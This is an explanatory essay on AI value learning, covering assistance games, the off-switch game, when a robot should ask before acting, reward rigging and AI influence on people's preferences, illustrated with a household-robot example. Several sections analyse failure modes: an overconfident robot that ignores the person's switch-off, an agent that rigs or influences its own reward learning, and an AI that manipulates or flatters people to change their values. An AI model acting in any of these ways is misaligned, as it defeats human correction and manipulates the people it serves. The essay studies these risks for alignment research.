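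where a_H is the person's action and a_R the robot's. The two actions together determine the chance of each next situation. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the most discounted reward on average over θ.

Since the person and the robot share a score, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the rules reward neither directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two can do as well as possible with policies that depend only on the current situation and the robot's current beliefs about θ. Finding the best pair of policies is then like planning for a single agent who cannot see θ. This planning is still hard, and it assumes that someone could program the person as well as the robot, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is infeasible.

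In a restricted version of this game, the person first demonstrates the task and the robot then works alone. The robot gets no more evidence about θ while it works, so in this model it should maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible.

### Why expert behaviour is a poor lesson

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that people do a task as well as they can and ignore the learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that behaving this way is often a bad way to teach. In their example, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

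An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she has almost no preference and makes 50 of both, which are worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. Making two staples is as good as making one of each when 92(1 − θ) = 51, so in the best solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

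The average gain is small, about 0.27 on a total of 69, because her preferences seldom fall in that range. Teaching mattered more when a simulated person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to act alone from a random square. An expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond its location. A demonstrator who was trying to teach visited both of the good areas. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two approaches on 500 random reward functions, described by either 3 or 10 features, and teaching gave better results on all their measures.

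They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption of expert behaviour. Suppose Ruth knows that the robot is watching, so she lays her wool jumper flat with exaggerated care, smoothing each sleeve twice. A robot that takes this for her normal routine will think she enjoys smoothing sleeves. A robot that expects lessons will mistake her ordinary tidying for teaching. A learning method can therefore also be wrong about whether people in a given setting are teaching. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026) proves that there is a hard bound on what a robot can infer if it only watches a person acting in isolation, however rational the person is. It also proves that an assistance game with a person who teaches can get past that bound.

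### What "before" can mean

In an assistance game, a single policy handles both learning and acting, so the robot can consider how each action will affect what it learns. Shah and others argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that this allows useful behaviour that a learner with separate learning and acting phases cannot show.

A robot that learns while it works can plan around answers it does not have yet. If it doesn't know whether Ruth wants her shirts folded or on hangers, it can wash them while it waits for her to come home, because they need washing either way. It can also learn from what she does while they work side by side, for example when she takes a shirt out of the dryer early. And it can ask only the questions that affect what it is about to do. It doesn't need to know how she feels about wool before it washes towels, whereas a robot that must finish learning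 first has to guess which questions will matter.

To gain these advantages, the robot needs a model of how people respond to it as well as how they behave alone, and planning under uncertainty takes far more computation than planning for a known goal.

RHollerith's condition was that an AI must learn human values correctly before it starts to intervene on humans' behalf. A workable reading is that before each act, the AI must know enough about the values that the act could damage. It can't be required to learn them before doing anything at all, because asking a question is an act, and so is hanging up one towel to see whether Ruth likes it. A laundry robot can meet the condition one load at a time. An AI whose first important act would change the whole world can't start small in this way, so it would have to know nearly everything about human values in advance.

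### When to act, ask or do nothing

How much an AI needs to know before acting depends on what is at stake. Suppose Ruth has not worn her winter coat for two years, and a robot could take it to a charity shop. Giving the coat away is worth 10 to her if she wants it gone and −40 if she does not. Leaving it in the wardrobe is worth 0. Asking her first takes 1 off the value of whatever the robot then does, because the question is a bother, but her answer tells the robot for certain whether she wants the coat gone.

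Let p be the probability that she wants the coat gone. Giving it away without asking is worth 10p − 40(1 − p), which is 50p − 40. Asking first is worth 10p − 1, because the AI then gives the coat away only if she wants it gone.

| p | Give it away | Ask first | Leave it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −37.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Leave it |
| 0.5 | −15 | 4 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.7 | −5 | 6 | 0 | Ask |
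| 0.9 | 5 | 8 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 0 | Give it away |

If the robot could not ask, it should give the coat away whenever p is above 0.8. If it can ask, it should give the coat away only when p is above 0.975, ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.975, and leave the coat alone when p is below 0.1.

The upper threshold depends only on the penalty for asking and the size of the possible loss. Asking is better than acting when 40(1 − p), the average loss that asking prevents, is more than 1, the penalty for asking. If the coat had belonged to Ruth's late mother and losing it were worth −4,000, the robot should ask unless it was more than 99.975 per cent sure. If the harm were great enough, almost no level of confidence would justify acting without asking, as long as there was someone to ask.

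### Letting the person switch it off

Suppose the robot says it is about to take the coat, then waits for Ruth to let it go ahead or switch it off. If she lets it go ahead only when she wants the coat gone, waiting is worth 10p. At p = 0.7, waiting is worth 7, compared with −5 for acting at once and 0 for leaving the coat. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell studied this choice in *The Off-Switch Game*, which Hadfield-Menell discussed on AXRP.

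Waiting is never worse than either alternative, since 10p is at least as large as both 50p − 40 and 0. A robot that is unsure what Ruth wants therefore has a reason to leave the switch in her hands, even without a rule requiring it. If she reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot was about to do harm. The reason disappears when p is exactly 1, because the robot can then learn nothing from her decision.

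The robot's reason to wait also weakens if Ruth makes mistakes. Suppose she decides wrongly one time in ten, whether or not she wants the coat gone. Waiting is then worth 9p − 4(1 − p), or 13p − 4. At p = 0.7 this is 5.1, and waiting is still the best choice. But above p = 36/37, about 0.973, the robot expects to do better by ignoring her. It could reach that point by being overconfident, or by underestimating how reliable her decisions are.

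### When the model of the person is false

All these thresholds assume that the robot's probabilities are right. After three refusals, the learner copied from the polite aliens assigned a probability of 0.985 to Ruth wanting a steam iron, when the right probability was 0.015. If buying the iron has the same payoffs as giving away the coat, the learner buys it without asking, because 0.985 is above the threshold of 0.975. The learner calculates an expected value of 9.25 for the purchase, but at the right probability the expected value is −39.25.

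Asking earlier would not have prevented the mistake. After one refusal, the learner is 0.8 confident that Ruth wants the iron, so it asks her. She says no, but it interprets this as politeness and its confidence rises to 0.941. It asks again, she says no again, and it buys the iron. It could also interpret her reaching for the off switch as politeness.

The more cautious version of that learner never gets above 0.9, so by the thresholds it should keep asking. But another question about the iron would teach it almost nothing, because it needs evidence about how people refuse things. A robot that keeps learning about Ruth is not safe if it never learns whether its model of her is wrong. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a robot that overlooked that the person was still finding out what they liked could leave them worse off than if they had no robot.

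### Choosing questions and knowing when to stop

In real tasks a robot has thousands of possible questions, and some are useless. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed up to 10 metres a second. A popular method at the time chose the question expected to rule out the most possibilities. It might therefore ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres a second, which nobody could answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options scores best under this method. The method had worked in practice only because computers failed to find that question.

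They proposed choosing the question with the largest information gain:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty when answering

Bıyık and colleagues' method favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. They also derived a stopping rule. Each question is assigned a cost, and the robot stops asking when the best available question would yield less information than it costs. Stopping then is safe because answers overlap, so a question is expected to add no more information later than it would now. They tested the method with 15 people in simulations and 12 using a real robot, and these users found the questions easier than those from the older method. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on an accurate model of how people answer.

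Measuring questions by information also ignores how much the answer matters. If the robot thinks yes and no are equally likely, asking whether Ruth wants her coat gives it one bit of information, and so does asking whether she likes her socks in pairs, although only the answer about the coat could prevent a serious loss. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, instead estimate how much an answer would improve what the robot does next, and ask only if the improvement is above a threshold. In the coat example, the answer improves the result by 7 at p = 0.7 and by 0.4 at p = 0.99, so a threshold of 1 gives the same rule as before. In a driving simulation with people who differed over speed, lanes and following distance, their method scored higher with fewer questions than asking at random or asking whenever the robot was unsure. The estimate is short-sighted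 because it assumes the robot will ask no more questions later. Myers and colleagues also set the threshold by trial, to get the number of questions they wanted, whereas a builder who cares about safety would have to base it on the possible harm.

A robot can also use its earlier lessons to choose its questions. In an example from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. They keep it well away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot sorts the features of the task into those the person taught well, those they taught badly and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes the third has almost no weight. It then asks mostly about the badly taught features, and can tell the person which feature to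 think about when answering.

In simulations, sorting the features in this way improved the learned reward by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with the standard method. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in one of the hardest cases. In a study with 12 people, the sorting and the explanations each improved the result, and they worked better together. Some participants disliked thinking about one feature at a time, because they could not show how to balance it against the others. There was some support for this complaint in the simulations, where the explanations helped at first but became less useful later when only one feature had been badly taught.

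Mistakes in the sorting affect what the robot asks about. A robot that wrongly listed distance from people as well taught would be confident about it and would seldom ask. The study with people avoided this problem because Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct sorting.

### Assistance games in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy problems with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without having seen the plan. The world has 1,100 positions for blocks and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each one wrongly placed or removed.

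A standard training method, PPO, produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned to stop placing them. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from action. Their program, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next move, and uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions.

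Laidlaw and colleagues also needed simulated people to train the assistant with. Programs that simply played well built much faster than real people, while programs that only imitated people built too slowly. The best simulated people combined imitation with planning, using data from just 18 recorded games by five players. They then compared the assistant with one they had trained to imitate an expert human helper.

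| Helper for the simulated person | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned to dig the foundation once a player had marked its outline, which requires little knowledge of the plan. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

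This is good evidence that learning while acting can work with a very large number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about when to act, because a wrong block in the game loses only one point and either player can remove it. The players also had a picture of the finished house, so they knew exactly what they wanted.

### What the theory guarantees

*AssistanceZero* offers no proof that its assistant will do well. The first efficient learning methods with such a proof, for assistance games that people play repeatedly, come from Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each of T rounds, the person sees their own current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The measure of failure is *assistance regret*:

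α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight) − (total reward actually earned)

With α = 1 this would compare the pair with the best fixed policies, but finding those policies is too hard. With ten possible preferences and five actions each, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set α to 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, and proved that no efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. Their methods keep the regret to roughly T^(3/4), or roughly T^(1/2) if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. Either way, the average reward per round eventually reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible.

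If the person and the assistant have five actions each, and the constant left out of the bound is 1, the slower guarantee is meaningless until about two trillion rounds, and the faster one until a few hundred million. Real learners may do much better than these worst cases. The assumptions are a more serious limit. The person must also follow a learning method, and it must seldom change what their actions mean, so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant is told the reward after every round, which Ruth's robot never is. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant did. And since a bad round only lowers the average, the assistant can give away the wrong coat from time to time and still meet the guarantee.

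### Acting so that mistakes can be undone

Sometimes the robot can't ask, for example because Ruth is travelling for a month. It could then put the coat in a box instead of taking it to the charity shop. Suppose this is worth 6 if she wants the coat gone, since it frees the space but leaves a job for later, and −2 if she doesn't, since she will have to unpack it. The expected value of boxing the coat is then 8p − 2. At p = 0.7 that is 3.6, which is better than leaving it (0) or giving it away (−5), but not as good as asking would be (6). When the robot can't ask, boxing is the best choice if p is between 0.25 and about 0.905.

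A reversible act can partly make up for missing knowledge because its worst result is mild. But a robot that chooses such acts by calculation will stop choosing them when it becomes confident, which is dangerous if it is overconfident. The alien learner, 0.985 confident, would expect a value of 5.9 from trying an iron for a month and 9.25 from buying one outright, so it would buy. If its builders made it start with a trial however sure it was, it would lose about 1.9 instead of 39.25 when mistaken. The rule gives up 4 each time the learner is right and saves 38 each time it is wrong, so it is worthwhile if confident judgements are wrong more than about one time in ten. Where the loss is larger, the rule is worthwhile at much lower error rates.

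An AI can also leave the final decision to the person. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an assistant that only gives advice of the form "have you considered doing this?" They note that an AI acting alone must be more risk-averse, because nobody is there to stop a bad decision. Their assistant also learns about the person's biases from the advice the person rejects. In simulated day-trip planning and stock management, advice worked better than learning a reward function and then taking over. An assistant that could also act for the person did better still, but was less safe.

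Another approach does not learn the person's values. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) have the robot increase a person's *empowerment*, meaning their ability to control their surroundings. In one example, a robot that tries to guess which of four doors someone wants opens only door B, which is the wrong door. A robot that increases empowerment opens B and C. Opening A or D would not add to the person's empowerment, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea from one step ahead to many. It avoids inferring rewards on the grounds that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to catastrophe.

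Keeping options open is a good default when the robot knows little, but the robot can't use it to work out which options matter. Ruth gains some options if the coat stays in her wardrobe and others if the wardrobe is emptied. The robot also has to know which acts it can undo. A coat boxed up in the dry cupboard of Ruth's old flat comes out unchanged, but one boxed up for a month in the damp flat may come out covered in mould. A rule that allows only reversible acts therefore depends on facts about the place, which a builder who moves the robot has to check again.

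## Keeping the AI from changing the values it is learning

A robot that learns while it works chooses whom to ask and when, and those choices can determine what it learns. Suppose the robot scores better if nobody wants ironed shirts, because leaving shirts creased takes no work. If it treats the first answer it gets as final, its best plan is to ask Ruth's teenage son, who does not care about creases. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) traces this problem to a difference between learning values and learning facts. An agent already has values when it learns new ones, and they affect how willing it is to learn and whether it tries to steer the result.

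### Rigging the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and treats the answer as final. A child who settles on banking will get a reward of 10, and one who settles on medicine will get 1, because a banker's goals are easier to meet.

Write h for the complete record of what the agent did and saw, and μ for the environment, which here means the answers the two parents would give. A learning process ρ gives each reward function R a probability once the record is complete. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles which reward function is right, so that the record only helps the agent work out which environment it is in:

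P(R | h, ρ) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy π makes no difference to the reward function it ends up with on average:

average over h, given π, of [Σ over R of P(R | h, ρ) × R] is the same for every π

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The child's process is always "ask a parent and obey", but its classification depends on the family.

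| What the child believes about its parents | Can it rig the answer? | Can it influence the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | No | No |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the child can't change the odds by choosing which parent to ask, because either parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". But in one family out of four, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child's career then depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the family makes either career the right one.

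An agent that can't rig the learning process can still do harm by influencing it. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that the reward is for a white win is one half either way, so the agent can't rig the process. It will still choose the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

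Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour. But the chess agent's learning process also has such a counterpart, and an agent using it would still lose on purpose. A designer therefore needs the right reward function as well as a process that the agent cannot influence.

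### Losing by every reward function

An agent that can rig its learning may choose something that is worse by every reward function it considers possible. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right.

| | Value by the banker reward function | Value by the doctor reward function | Value the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
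| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both of the first two columns. The agent asks the mother anyway, because it scores each choice by the reward function that the choice leaves it with. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. Every riggable process has some relabelling of its reward functions under which the best policy does accept one.

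### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the right reward function by what would have happened without the agent. They imagine a reward function written down in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximise the function that was in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot change which function that is. If it is told to maximise the function that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. If it is told to maximise the function that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still write its own, but doing so would teach it nothing about the function it should maximise.

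Formally, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and sets

P(R | μ) = Σ over h of P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues tested it on a grid of 12 squares, where an agent could walk to some money, a stethoscope or either parent. The agent lost 0.1 reward at each step. Their default policy was to walk straight to the mother, which made her answer the correct one.

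| What the agent believes the parents will say | What the ordinary learner does | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer | Score with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

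The middle row is the most worrying because, until the agent asks, it counts the money at half its value to a banker, which is more than it could ever earn as a doctor. A robot with this flaw would have a good reason never to ask Ruth what she wants if it expected her to want ironed shirts.

With this repair, the designer still has to choose the default policy. If that policy had gone to the father, his answer would have been the correct one. The designer must also define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. This complicates the plan of starting with an AI that accepts correction and settling the difficult questions later.

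### When people's values really change

Nothing the child does changes its parents' minds, but Ruth might come to like creased shirts if the robot praised them often enough. Assistance games exclude this case because the person's reward function is set at the start and doesn't change.

This problem could be very large for a superintelligence. If its goal is to satisfy human values, whatever they are, it may find changing people's values easier than changing the world to suit them. The AI could do this without changing its own goal, which would still be to "satisfy human values" after it had changed what humans value. So the AI would not be stopped by the tendency, commonly argued for, of intelligent agents to protect their goals because an agent with a different goal would serve the present one badly.

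Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose reward function can change, including as a result of the AI's actions. Suppose Ruth has a robot that can iron her shirts, and an ironed shirt is worth 6 a week to her and a creased one −8. The robot could instead spend the first week persuading her to like the creased look, after which a creased shirt would be worth 10 to her and an ironed one still 6. Over ten weeks, ironing is the better plan under her original reward function but not under the new one.

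| Reward function that scores each week | Iron every week | Persuade her and never iron |
|---|---|---|
| The one she has that week | 60 | 82 |
| The one she has at the end | 60 | 100 |
| The one she had at the start | 60 | −80 |

If each week is judged by the values she holds that week, persuasion scores higher from the fifth week onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't switch back after changing from one to the other. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause it.

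They compare the top row to recommender systems trained on clicks, and the middle row to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. That training can reward an answer for flattering the rater or hiding information. The bottom row resembles a learner that works out a reward function once and then maximises it.

There is evidence that people's preferences shift as they use current AI systems. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned each of them a partner for a five-minute conversation. On average, the 529 people assigned an AI became more willing to choose one next time, regardless of their original preference. In a 28-day study of 981 people, carried out with OpenAI,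 daily conversations moved preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. Some of this may be ordinary learning, because people who expected a cold machine and found a helpful one have reason to reconsider. The results don't distinguish that from a change in what people want for its own sake.

Longer exposure to AI also affects people. In every group of the experiment in *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a language model and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a three-week experiment with 12 sessions, and its title gives the main finding.

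### Fixing the values at a date

A designer could tell the AI to serve the values people had on a certain day. The robot would then have no reason to persuade Ruth, as the bottom row of her table shows. But if she later came to like linen, which looks better creased, the robot would go on ironing, and might even try to talk her out of linen. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Holding a person's original values fixed can also lead an AI to change that person for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that acts on his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, though he is unhappy at every step.

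*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that widespread use of systems with fixed values could slow moral change by anchoring people to values that are becoming obsolete. A superintelligence would make this worse, because it would soon create choices that nobody had considered when those values were fixed.

### Letting people judge the changes

The alternative is to let people's values change as long as they approve. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want AI to keep these changes coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the people themselves on reflection.

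When an AI can change a person's values, it is hard to decide whether the person's earlier or later values should be used to judge the change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. It learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating badly and truly content. She approves of the outcome, though it would have horrified her at the start. The same could happen to a society over time, with each generation approving a small change even though the first would have rejected the eventual result.

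Carroll and colleagues propose requiring every version of the person to agree. The AI's policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person could come to have, and no other policy that meets this condition may be better by one of those functions without being worse by another. If doing nothing is worth 0 to Ruth, persuading her and never ironing fails, because it is worth −80 by her original values. Ironing every week passes. But so does ironing for six weeks and leaving the shirts creased for four, which is worth 4 by her original values and 76 by the new ones, so the rule does not settle how much persuasion is acceptable. In other cases the rule allows the AI only to do nothing. This happens with Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist, because the two versions of Bob disagree completely. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and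 each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

### Forbidding some kinds of influence

A designer could instead ban lies, threats and addictive rewards, and allow honest argument. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that an AI must not cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones.

The numbers in a model cannot show which changes to a person's values are acceptable. Suppose that the robot persuades Ruth to do physiotherapy exercises, rather than persuading her to wear creased shirts. She dislikes the exercises at −8 and later enjoys them at 10, so the table stays the same, yet most people would call this help. Someone has to judge which kinds of persuasion are acceptable.

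Banning all influence isn't realistic either. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people form many preferences while answering questions about them. People favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than its death rate, though the odds are the same. They also tend to like an option more once they have chosen it. A robot that asks Ruth whether she minds creases has therefore already influenced her a little. An AI that plans only one step ahead wouldn't run long campaigns of persuasion, but it would still choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

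### A test for overriding someone's preferences

An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* offers a test for whether an AI overrides a person's reward function R. It does if it puts the person in a situation where their own policy has high regret, meaning that the policy does much worse by R than the best one would. For example, if the robot corrects Ruth's false belief about how much electricity the dryer uses, she chooses better by her own values and her regret falls. If it frightens her with a false story about balconies, her regret rises. The appendix distinguishes informative from manipulative advertising in the same way.

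The test requires knowing the reward function R in advance. After ten weeks of creased shirts, Ruth's regret is 140 by her original reward function. But her behaviour fits equally well with her still being rational and now liking creases, in which case her regret is zero. The appendix treats this second explanation as very unlikely, which is a normative assumption.

The test also has no natural baseline. It measures regret against the best outcome the AI could have brought about, so a robot that left Ruth's false belief alone would also count as overriding her. Taken literally, the test requires the robot to make her perfectly rational, whether or not she wants that. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

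### Safeguards that depend on the setting

Several of these safeguards compare the world with one in which the AI did nothing. The counterfactual repair does this when its default is leaving the AI switched off, and so does the rule that every version of the person must agree. The comparison is fairly easy for the first robot in Ruth's flat, since she did her own washing the week before, but much harder for a new system in a society that already relies on AI. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI every day. A record of what these people want today may already reflect the influence of earlier systems.

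The aliens in Hobson's thought experiment might have planned to switch on their superintelligence in a world that had never had AI. An instruction to serve "the values people had before this machine started" would then have referred to values that no AI had influenced. If humans copied the instruction, it would refer to the values of people who had been talking to chatbots for years.

Which methods of persuasion a ban lists depends on how minds work. If flattery has no effect on the aliens, their list may not include it.

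A learning process with no explicit safeguard can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. If the aliens all want the same things, a learner that asks any one of them and obeys cannot rig the answer by choosing whom to ask, and their engineers might never notice that it makes this choice. In Ruth's flat, the same learner could get a different answer by asking her son instead of her.

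## Testing the method on new people and new tasks

A learning method can go wrong with people or tasks its builders never tried, even if it has a safeguard against every failure they thought of. Selling the laundry robot to Tomas would test its method on a new person, and asking it to pack Ruth's suitcase would test it on a new task. A method can pass one test and fail the other. Evidence on both comes from a small cooking game and, on a much larger scale, from language models.

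### Learning how much people help

Experiments on IRL often use computer programs in place of people, but Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, asked 300 US adults to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which players make onion soup within a time limit. Each soup takes three onions and earns 10 points for the player who delivers it. The onions are close to the stove in the left kitchen and a long walk from it in the right kitchen. The left player can save the other player the walk by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but loses cooking time.

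Each participant played three 60-second rounds, with the easy kitchen in rounds 1 and 3 and the hard one in round 2. The other player was always a program, though the participants did not know this. When the program had the hard kitchen, it called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2 it had the easy kitchen, and the researchers chose at random whether it would pass onions to the participant or share none.

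In the study, 190 participants identified as White and 110 as Latino. Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino participants to help more, because earlier research describes Latino culture in the US as more collectivist. In round 1 they did, handing over 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for the White participants.

The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences within each group. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that gender, age, race and politics together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in helping. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White one about 61 times in a hundred. A robot that guessed Tomas's generosity from his ethnic group would do only a little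 better than one that guessed at random.

The researchers then took every trip in round 1 that began with picking up an onion and ended at the player's own pot or at the bridge. Of these 2,958 trips, 476 ended at the bridge. They used IRL to learn four reward functions, one each from the Latino participants' trips, the White participants' trips, the helping trips alone and the cooking trips alone. Each was a small neural network that turned 18 numbers describing the game, such as the player's position and whether an onion lay on the bridge, into a reward. Training adjusted the network until an agent that maximised the reward moved around the kitchen much as the people had.

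To compare the results, they defined a *sharing ratio*:

sharing ratio = average reward per step on a sharing path / average reward per step on a cooking path

They rescaled the rewards to a common range before averaging. If the reward averages 0.45 on the sharing path and 0.6 on the cooking path, the ratio is 0.75. The ratio measures how highly the learned reward function scores sharing relative to cooking, not how many onions an agent hands over. Because it uses averages per step, it also does not directly count the extra time a longer path takes, which is what a player gives up to help.

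The ratio was highest for the agent trained only on helping, followed by the agents trained on Latino participants, White participants, and only on cooking. The helping-only and cooking-only agents are a useful check on the measure because the researchers knew in advance which should value sharing more. The reward functions learned from both groups gave a high value to onions in the player's own pot. The one learned from Latino participants gave a higher value than the other to an onion on the bridge and to the other player holding an onion.

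Oliveira and colleagues applied the reward functions, without further training, to six new kitchens. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same in one. The ratio was still higher for the Latino-trained agent in all six. This is encouraging, because theorems on transferable rewards don't generally guarantee that a reward function learned in a single environment will transfer. But the participants played only in the original kitchen, so it is unknown whether real players would have helped as much in the new ones as the learned rewards imply.

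### From onions to money

The most ambitious test replaced the kitchen with a task about donating money. One agent starts with 5 units of money and another with 2. At each of 100 steps, both lose 1 or 2 units to expenses, and the first agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit. Every 6 to 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the other receives 2. By a rough calculation, the first agent earns about 1.3 units a step and spends 1.2, so it roughly breaks even. The other earns about a quarter of a unit a step and will have no money most of the time unless the first agent donates.

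The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on which it has money, and loses 1 when its balance falls to zero. It also gets a reward when the other agent has money. The researchers set that reward to 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 for the White-trained one, the values IRL had given in the cooking game to the other player holding an onion. After practising the task, the Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one. Both tended to donate when they had plenty of money and the other agent had run out.

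Once those two numbers were in place, the result could hardly have come out the other way. Write S for how well a policy does for the agent itself and O for how well it does for the other agent. Let L be the best policy when the other's money has a weight of 0.27, and W the best policy when it has a weight of 0.08. Since each policy is best by its own weight,

S(L) + 0.27 × O(L) ≥ S(W) + 0.27 × O(W)

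S(W) + 0.08 × O(W) ≥ S(L) + 0.08 × O(L)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives 0.19 × (O(L) − O(W)) ≥ 0, so in any task the agent with the larger weight leaves the other at least as well off as the agent with the smaller weight does. The agents learned by trial and error and may have fallen a little short of their best policies, but the donation task mainly demonstrated what the weights do.

The difficult part was matching features of the onion task to features of the money task, and the researchers did that by hand. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource". Another person might have chosen differently. An onion in the pot is progress towards a soup, which is not quite the same as owning something. The 18 numbers also included one for the agent itself holding an onion, which looks like a more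 literal match. Oliveira and colleagues say that hand-made features can introduce bias, and they leave learning such features to future work. The experiment therefore shows that a learned value can move to a new task after a person has worked out what it means there.

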